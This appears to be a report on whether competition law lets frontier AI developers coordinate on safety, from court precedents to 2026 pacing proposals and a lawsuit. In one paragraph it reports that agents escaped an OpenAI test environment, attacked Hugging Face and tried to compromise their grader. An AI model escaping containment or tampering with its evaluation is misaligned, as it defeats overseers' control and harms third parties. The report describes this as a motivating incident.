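Inspection has been the most dependable of the safeguards. Bank charter value mattered less once supervision improved, and reactors did not become less safe under market prices while inspectors stayed on site. Gorton and Zhang argue that banks need some secrecy to prevent panics, but that secrecy works only if officials who can see what the public can't carry out credible examinations. Smallpox inspectors could rely on a list of samples and a sealed room. AI inspectors have no equivalent of a balance sheet to show when a model has become dangerous, and no reliable test for every harmful ability. Having fewer developers to watch, the benefit Altman mentioned, would not give inspectors those tests.

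The comparison with reactors fails because AI models can be copied. Frontier training needs data centres and advanced chips, much as uranium enrichment needs large plants and rare material, but one copy of a finished model is enough to make more, as with a virus sample. Banking shows a milder version of the problem. Once money-market funds offered something close to a bank deposit in the late 1970s, limits on the number of banks no longer kept competition out. Gorton and Zhang warn that rules for individual banks can push risk towards companies the rules don't cover.

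Smallpox is also becoming easier to recreate. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had assembled the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The two authorised laboratories still hold the only known smallpox samples, but a group with enough skill might no longer need one. The falling cost of matching last year's AI models weakens a licensing scheme in the same way, and much faster than the forty years it took with smallpox.

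## Does competition law allow rivals to be restricted for the sake of safety?

Statutes protected banks and nuclear operators from competition, and laboratories gave up their smallpox samples at the World Health Organization's request. If frontier developers wanted similar limits before any government acted, they would have to agree on them among themselves. American courts have refused for decades to excuse such agreements on the ground that competition is dangerous. The courts are more tolerant when rivals test products together or warn each other about hazards.

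### The engineers' argument

The leading case concerned the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to tell a client their prices until the client had chosen an engineer. Clients therefore could not compare prices before choosing. They had to pick one engineer by reputation, negotiate a fee, and start again with another if the talks failed. In 1972 the US government sued the society under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

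The society replied that bidding would push engineers to offer the lowest price, and that cheap designs would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence without asking whether it was true. The trial court had made no findings on whether bidding led to dangerous buildings, and the justices held that it didn't need to. They reasoned roughly as follows:

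1. Despite its name, the rule of reason doesn't admit every reasonable argument. It asks whether an agreement promotes competition or suppresses it.
2. The ban could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than bidding would. The society's defence therefore confirmed that the ban suppressed competition.
3. Congress had already decided that competition improves products in every respect, including safety, and a court can't reopen that decision for one industry.
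4. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

The Court called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An industry that believes it would work better as a monopoly has to make that case to Congress.

An agreement to slow AI down because rivalry makes developers careless has the same structure. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues explains why such an agreement might prevent a disaster, but the benefit in that model comes entirely from weaker competition, so citing it in court would help whoever was challenging the agreement.

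The judgment left some room for safety restrictions. The Court noted in a footnote that lower courts had upheld sales restrictions meant to protect the public from a hazardous product, provided they didn't harm competition. The society could also ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left open whether a profession could ever justify a restriction by benefits other than competition. He still voted against the society because its ban was far too broad, applying even when a client had given several engineers complete information about a project.

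### Dentists, defence lawyers and college athletes

Later defendants gave other public-interest reasons for restricting competition. In the 1970s, dental insurers in Indiana wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists for X-rays to check what patients needed. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send them, claiming that insurers would misjudge the X-rays and patients would suffer. One of its founders had earlier given colleagues a simpler reason, that "the name of the game is money." The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson.

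In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found the dentists' policy of withholding X-rays from insurers unlawful under the rule of reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, had found no evidence that patients received worse care when insurers saw the X-rays. In a brief for the FTC, the Justice Department said the Court therefore didn't need to decide how to treat a health justification supported by evidence. AI developers could probably offer better evidence of danger than the dentists did. But the engineers' case suggests that evidence won't help if the alleged danger is competition itself.

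About 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, regularly defended people too poor to pay, for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. The boycott badly disrupted the criminal courts, and within two weeks the city agreed to $35. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the old rates were too low and that higher pay would improve the defence of poor people. It still held the boycott illegal per se, saying it was not its task to judge the "social utility or political wisdom" of a price-fixing agreement. It compared the per se rule to a speed limit, which a driver breaks whether or not anyone gets hurt.

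The lawyers wanted more money, whereas developers that paused might lose money. I don't expect that difference to make an agreement to pause lawful, because courts usually treat agreements to sell less the same way as agreements to charge more.

The Court kept to this position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs most American college sport, limited what colleges could give their athletes. It asked for lenient treatment because it served educational aims as well as commercial ones. The justices unanimously refused, citing the Court's rulings against the engineers and the defence lawyers, and said that only Congress could grant such an exemption. They upheld an order striking down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships.

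The trial court had let other limits stand, because some fans value college sport for being different from professional sport. A social aim can therefore count if a company shows that pursuing it makes the product more attractive to customers. A developer could argue that businesses will buy more AI if they trust a common safety test. It would be harder to argue that customers benefit when every developer withholds its best model.

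### When rivals write the safety standard

Competitors can also restrict each other through technical standards. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic conduit, which is plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit said plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire. Before the vote, they recruited 230 new members, paid their costs and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

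In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield the largest steel-conduit maker from a $3.8 million verdict, which the law tripled. The company had followed the rules of a standards-setting association, but the jury found that it had subverted the association's process. The Court noted that agreeing on a standard implies agreeing not to make or buy products that fail it. Courts still judge most standards by the rule of reason, because standards can help buyers when experts decide on the merits and interested companies can't control the outcome.

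The danger to newcomers was even clearer in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device also sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter implying that a newcomer's device was unsafe, and his company used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. The Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing.

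Frontier developers take part in shared testing and publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a 2026 newsletter article, points out that a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Given the rulings in Allied Tube and Hydrolevel, developers would be wise to advise on these thresholds but let independent experts set them.

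### What governments may do and companies may ask for

The society cited the Brooks Act as proof that its ban was reasonable, because the act requires federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the society wanted, without comparing prices first. The Court answered that a buyer may decide not to look for lower prices, but sellers may not conspire to impose that decision on all buyers.

The same limit can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who imposes it. Congress can also exempt an industry from antitrust law, as it has partly done for farm cooperatives and insurance. States have some freedom to restrict competition too. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to raise their price, because the state itself had adopted and enforced it.

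Companies don't automatically share this immunity. In the Indiana case, the Court said that private collusion in line with a state's policy is immune only if the state actually supervises it. In 2015 it applied this rule to North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, after the board told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. A state AI licensing board made up of frontier developers would also need state supervision to be immune. Informal federal approval is not enough either. When oil companies claimed in the 1930s that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, the Court ruled that this knowledge gave them no immunity.

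US antitrust law treats companies that ask the government for a limit differently from companies that agree on one among themselves. In the 1950s, a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt long-distance truckers, partly through organisations that looked independent. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court protected the campaign even though the railroads wanted to damage their competitors. It held that the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics, and that people must be free to petition their government.

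Frontier developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to cap licences at nine, even if their main motive was to shut out a tenth developer. This is one reason accusations of regulatory capture rarely become antitrust cases. But the developers couldn't apply the cap among themselves while they waited for Congress. The defence lawyers in Washington also wanted new legislation, but the Court condemned their boycott because they had used a restraint of trade to get it.

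### The European rules

European law has an explicit exception for useful restrictions. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) allows one that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restrictions that aren't indispensable.
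- It leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

The closest precedent for what AI developers would need is a decision about washing machines. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement among manufacturers with over 90 per cent of European sales to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines. The Commission counted the benefit to society of lower pollution, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. It has since become more cautious, and its 2023 guidelines generally count such wider benefits only if the customers who pay largely belong to the group that gains. Preventing an AI catastrophe would probably meet this test, because customers would be among the victims. But frontier developers that all stopped training would struggle to show that much competition remained, whereas the washing-machine makers still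 competed for every sale.

A restriction can also be lawful without an exemption under Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar rule that prevented lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the court held that it didn't infringe Article 101, because the bar could reasonably think it necessary for lawyers' independence and professional secrecy. The court later applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. This approach leaves much more room for self-regulation than the American engineers' case did.

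On December 21, 2023, the court narrowed this route. One case concerned the European Super League, a planned football competition that UEFA and FIFA had opposed by threatening clubs and players with sanctions. Another concerned the International Skating Union, which could ban skaters for life if they entered events it hadn't authorised. The court held that the Wouters reasoning doesn't apply to an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. Such an agreement is lawful only if it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). An agreement to pause would probably fall into this group, since Article 101(1) lists limits on production and technical development among its examples of prohibited agreements.

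Competition law can also protect safety directly. In July 2021 the Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over systems that use a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total, while Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, including a common filler neck and joint software for dosing the fluid.

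If AI developers set a common testing standard, they should make it a minimum. An agreement not to test more than the standard requires would hold safety down, and competition law would be right to stop it. An agreement to pause development is harder to classify, because it limits what the models can do but leaves each developer free to be more careful.

### An agreed cap or pause

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent this. Developers that agree to stop making and releasing products are, in form, agreeing to restrict output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se.

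The risk depends on the design. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose testing models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer and the others stop work on similar models until they have made them safe. Felstead goes through the four versions of their scheme:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, because nobody has agreed to anything.
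- The developers sign a contract to pause when any of them finds a dangerous capability. This version runs a considerable risk of per se treatment.
- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells everyone when to pause. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work, but independent testing by objective criteria gives the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
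- A law requires the pause, so obeying it doesn't violate competition law.

The legally safest kind of voluntary pause is also the weakest. The earlier discussion of cartels suggested that a pause would need monitoring and penalties to last, but Felstead points out that these would prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The companies would also face lawsuits from customers, who can claim triple damages, and from state attorneys general. Prosecutors can treat per se violations as crimes.

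The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a joint investment in safety research where each company sets its own timetable. That is sensible legal advice, but the second arrangement leaves out the collective slowdown that was supposed to stop the race.

A cap on the number of developers would be legally riskier than a pause, because the companies agreeing to it would be limiting other companies as well as themselves. If they asked chip makers not to supply a newcomer, a court would probably treat this as a group boycott.

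### A merger for safety's sake

A merger between the two leading developers could give the combined company a longer lead to spend on safety, but the Clayton Act doesn't allow that benefit as a defence. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the city's second and third largest commercial banks argued that their merger would help them compete with New York banks and bring business to Philadelphia. The Supreme Court held that "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits" couldn't save a merger that substantially lessened competition.

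A merger can be illegal even if it improves quality. A hospital system in Idaho bought a large group of doctors, which gave it nearly 80 per cent of the primary-care doctors in the town of Nampa. The trial judge believed that patients would get better care but still ordered the system to sell the group, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015.

Merging companies can point to benefits that offset the harm to competition, if the benefits are verifiable and impossible without the merger. Teaching a careless developer better safety practice might qualify, but weakening the incentive to race would not, because that is the harm itself. The companies might have a stronger case if one of them was about to fail and had no other buyer, since the law makes an exception for failing firms. The authorities could also decide not to sue, although states and private parties still might.

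Legislatures can write a wider defence. After the Philadelphia decision, Congress allowed bank mergers whose benefit to the community clearly outweighs the loss of competition. In 2008 the British government cleared the merger of Lloyds TSB and HBOS to protect financial stability, despite its competition authority's concerns. An AI merger clause could follow either example, but someone would have to decide how much added safety justifies losing a competitor.

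### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair critical software before the full release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter April 2026* (2026).

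That month, Madhavi Singh argued on the competition-policy site ProMarket that the project might violate section 1. The members share technical information and best practices, which could align their behaviour in the market. They also get a head start, since Google can secure its browser before competing browser makers can, and the security company CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller rivals lack. Google, which makes its own frontier models, is a member, but OpenAI is not. Singh suggested that a court might see a collective refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

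Singh also doubts that the danger justified the secrecy. OpenAI once withheld an early model, GPT-2, as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm OpenAI had warned of did not appear after release. The GPT-2 case is a reason to check such claims, but it is weak evidence about a model that had already found thousands of vulnerabilities.

The per se argument seems to me the weakest part of the case. Courts reserve per se treatment for boycotts among direct competitors, usually ones that have market power or control something their rivals need. Anthropic built the model alone, and a company may generally choose its own customers. The project would face more legal risk if its members helped decide who else got access. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down rules that let newspapers in a shared news service keep out their local competitors. A coalition of frontier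 developers that reserved chips or models for its members, and let them vote on applicants, would look a lot like that news service.

Members need to exchange details of vulnerabilities, but not prices or release dates. Singh recommends that the companies submit the project to the Justice Department, which could limit what they exchange and how long access stays exclusive, and decide whether members may use the model to improve their own products.

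### Testing models together

Joint testing carries the least antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks such tests probably raise no serious competition concerns, and that most would survive a rule-of-reason challenge. The companies are producing something together, and each remains free to release its models when it likes.

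The risk rises as testing moves closer to commercial decisions. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the two companies may have tested only public models because they feared scrutiny of deeper testing. Testing an unreleased model could show a competitor what is coming and roughly when. An outside laboratory could reduce this problem by running the tests and reporting only safety findings. If the companies then agreed not to release any model that failed, this would again be a pausing agreement.

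### The existing shelters

Several laws and procedures already protect cooperation between competitors, but they were mostly built for research and emergencies.

| Shelter | What it covers | Protection against private lawsuits | Would it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and production | Rule of reason, and no triple damages for registered ventures | No |
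| Defense Production Act, voluntary agreements | Agreements the government sponsors for national defence | A defence for companies that follow the agreement | Possibly |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exchange of information about cyber threats | An exemption | No |
| Cybersecurity policy statement of 2014 | Technical threat information | None, though courts may find it persuasive | No |
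| Business review letter | One proposed arrangement | None | Only if the Justice Department approved |

The Cooperative Research Act would suit joint testing well if the companies signed a contract. It excludes agreements that restrict what members sell and, with a narrow exception, agreements that restrict their other research. An agreement to pause would restrict both sales and research.

Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act look more promising. The president can sponsor one to meet a direct threat to national defence, a term that includes the protection of critical infrastructure. The attorney general has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But nobody has used it to make an industry produce less of its main product,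 and a court might find that a pause goes beyond what a law meant to keep supplies flowing allows. A pause agreement would also need a president who wanted to slow AI down.

A business review letter is easier to get. A company describes its plan, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department did this quickly for medical suppliers during the pandemic. But a letter doesn't bind customers, states or later administrations.

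In their joint 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq describes the statement as a useful model for reports of AI vulnerabilities and misuse. The statement is much less helpful on release dates, training investment and the pace of development, which companies compete on.

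General guidelines would help most with arrangements between these extremes, but the United States has had none since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could replace it. With nine frontier developers, up to six could have collaborated within this limit, so the presumption would not have protected an agreement among nearly all of them. It also did not cover agreements that are illegal per se.

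The agencies asked the public for comments on new guidelines in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, wanted the agencies to presume that genuine AI research and testing ventures promote competition. The comment period closed in May, and in September the Justice Department was still considering guidance on AI safety.

### Does the law need to change?

Felstead proposes several changes. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research and invite developers to apply for business reviews. Congress could exempt the exchange of information about frontier AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do this, and the institute also proposes letting the authorities ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct under the exemption. Congress could also amend the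 Cooperative Research Act to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, but he doesn't expect one soon.

Only the last two would clearly protect a pause. The others would mostly reassure companies about cooperation that is probably already lawful, which would still help if their lawyers are refusing to approve it.

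Opponents of an exemption reply that preventing catastrophes counts in favour of an agreement under existing law. Several current and former antitrust officials have taken a similar view of ordinary safety cooperation. The legal argument would be roughly that safety is part of a product's quality, and the Supreme Court said in the engineers' case that competition is supposed to improve quality. Customers also buy more of a product they trust. A catastrophe could destroy the market for every developer, so measures that prevent one protect competition in the long run. The Court has also accepted that some products, such as league sports, need joint rules to exist at all.

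I find this convincing for testing and warnings but not for a general pause. If developers share a test for whether a model can copy itself, the public benefits even if they compete just as hard. If they all stop training, the public benefits only because they have stopped competing, and the engineers lost with that argument. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient because the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people who never bought the product. But courts are reluctant to accept benefits to other people as an excuse for harming customers.

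A short pause tied to a joint investigation might have a better chance of being lawful. Suppose several developers found the same dangerous capability, asked an independent laboratory to study it and agreed not to release affected models until the laboratory reported. The restriction would support a real joint project, and courts often judge such side agreements by the rule of reason. The companies would have to show that the pause was no longer or broader than the investigation needed. No court has ruled on an arrangement like this for AI, so the first developers to try it would be taking a legal risk.

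## What happened when leading developers asked to slow down together in 2026?

In 2026 several frontier developers publicly discussed slowing down together before a court or an authority had told them whether they could. Anthropic asked for a waiver of antitrust law in September. OpenAI replied that it was already discussing safety with its rivals and needed no waiver. Within a week of Anthropic's request, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. None of the companies asked for a limit on the number of developers, but several critics expected the plan to keep newcomers out.

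### The first calls, June to September

In June, Anthropic ended an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, with its conditional offer to pause. According to Felstead, Anthropic didn't think AI could yet do this without people, but warned that AI was already speeding up AI development at an alarming pace. Anthropic could have slowed down alone, but it tied the offer to verification because a rival that kept going would have gained ground, and Anthropic couldn't easily check what happened inside other companies.

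In July, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Later that month, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its main request, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Signing did not commit anyone to using that option, so people who disagreed about how dangerous 2026's models were could all sign it. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario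 Amodei, and several of his co-founders. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for at most four months, resigned and published a post accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives". The post drew 165 million views, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion article that suggests Anthropic's investors may have helped spread it.

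### What Amodei asked for

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the industry down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

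Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two, if developers used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which developers and governments didn't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
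2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The request for a waiver concerned the second step, the only one that requires competitors to agree on their speed. Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by The Indian Express. In a footnote he mentioned government mediation as another possibility. According to Holland & Knight, such coordination could cover the computing power developers use for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

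Read literally, the waiver would protect discussions between the companies but not an agreement to slow down. Protecting discussions would still be useful, because notes from a meeting where rivals discussed their speed would be good evidence for anyone who later accused them of making an agreement. Amodei did not address the lack of protection for an agreement itself, perhaps because he expected a law to provide it. He called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, since it would also bind those that refused to cooperate.

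Under this report's definition, he asked for a pacing agreement, not an entry limit. He did not ask for permission to merge, turn away new developers or stop suppliers from serving them. He also wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training.

### The answers of the other developers

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed different versions of the plan within hours (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. He firmly committed OpenAI to the plan's first step, which a company can take alone, but made hardly any commitment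 to the second.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join the call to slow down. On September 15 he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to, and said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta could make that decision alone, so it raised no antitrust question.

On the same day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not a wider agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

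Anthropic and OpenAI therefore didn't necessarily disagree about the law. Existing rules probably allow rivals to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, as Lehane assumed. Amodei wanted to discuss how fast to develop new models, which rivals can't agree on without legal risk. However, an outsider can't easily tell which subject came up in a private meeting, and Lehane's remark soon appeared in a lawsuit.

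Neither the US nor the Chinese government supported the plan. President Donald Trump called fears about AI risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. China's Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper was essentially criticizing the plan as an entry limit aimed at China.

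### Why officials and smaller companies objected

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the first public sign of how the Trump administration saw the request. At Georgetown University on September 15, he stressed that his views were personal, and he didn't name Anthropic. He said that companies asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". The regulations would be barriers to entry that protected existing companies, he said, and if an exemption were added, "everyone should be deeply suspicious".

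Economic theory partly supports Ferguson, since a cartel needs barriers to entry to last and would want this combination. But companies sincerely seeking a slowdown for safety would want it too, to stop holdouts from undoing the slowdown. The combination is a good reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't show what the companies' motives are.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, more bluntly told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" to let them set up a cartel. He also disputed the independence of METR, the research organisation that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes one such tie through Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that pays part of METR's costs. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden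 Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Gomez had an obvious interest, since Cohere competes with the companies that would have taken part. But the waiver might also have affected the position of outsiders like Cohere, and nobody had invited them to participate.

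Other critics accepted that the danger might be real but didn't want the industry to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he writes but objects that every proposal benefits Anthropic. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill and earn a fraction of what its staff do would probably end up applying for jobs there. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

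In October, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined the opposition. The summary of Hanley and Rao (2026) in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and says they offer a way to structure safety talks without one.

Some critics said a waiver was unnecessary because existing law already allowed cooperation against catastrophic risks, and others said it was dangerous because it would strengthen the largest companies. The first objection applies to a waiver only for conversations the law already permits, which would change very little and could do little damage. The second applies to a waiver covering limits on development, a major change that could do a lot of damage if companies abused it. Amodei's phrase "certain kinds of safety conversations" was too vague to show which he wanted,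 and more exact wording might have answered some of his critics.

### What Washington offered instead

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, were already working on a more limited exemption. Their proposal would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from them. On September 17, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, and a Bloomberg source said the senators' text was already in the bill.

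The proposal covered warnings but didn't mention the pace of development. Under it, OpenAI could have told Anthropic exactly how its agents escaped in July, but the two companies could not have agreed to stop training similar agents until they understood the problem. Even so, lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

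On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These commitments resemble Amodei's first step. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public would be at risk if even one company retreated from its voluntary promises, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

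### What antitrust experts thought

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a survey of antitrust experts whom it describes as coming from across the political spectrum. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked them to suppose that competing AI companies agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Should the law treat this as ordinary safety cooperation, or as conduct that needs special protection? The Chamber offered two positions to react to:

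- No exemption is needed, because existing law can already tell genuine, narrow safety cooperation from agreements that merely restrict competition.
- An exemption or guidance is needed, because agreements to slow innovation are legally risky whatever the motive.

The experts answered anonymously and in their own words. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, for example through business review letters. One wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they could not be trusted to keep it safe. A third accepted an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without either.

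The most interesting answer came from an expert who rejected the Chamber's first position as badly reasoned. That position would invite the authorities to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which the expert thought the Supreme Court's decision against the engineers might forbid. The authorities also lack the expertise to do this, and advocates of other social and economic aims would soon demand the same treatment. The expert therefore preferred guidance, which the authorities can withdraw more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

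The survey is much more useful for its arguments than as a measure of opinion. The Chamber chose the experts, and its summary uses words such as "most" and "several" instead of counts. Its second position also combined an exemption with guidance, which most of the experts wanted to keep separate. Several experts discussed "legitimate cooperation" or technical standards in general, so it is unclear how many of the experts thought existing law would permit an actual slowdown.

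### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent a wider class of customers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the companies agreed to slow improvements to competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

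They have no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. They rely on public statements and press reports, and say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their account runs as follows:

1. Amodei's essay was the offer, and the favourable replies of the other executives were the acceptance.
2. Amodei wrote that a waiver would be necessary, so the companies knew that their coordination was legally risky.
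3. No waiver existed, and no law or agency had told them to coordinate.
4. Altman said on September 14 that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane confirmed the next day that talks were under way. The plaintiffs treat this as proof of intent.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The concession is sensible because the Supreme Court protected such joint requests when truckers sued over the railroads' lobbying campaign.

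Using the waiver request as evidence gives companies a reason not to ask publicly whether they may coordinate, since a company that coordinates quietly provides its opponents with no such material unless someone finds out. If the argument succeeds, developers will probably become less willing to discuss their plans in the open, where critics such as Gomez can respond.

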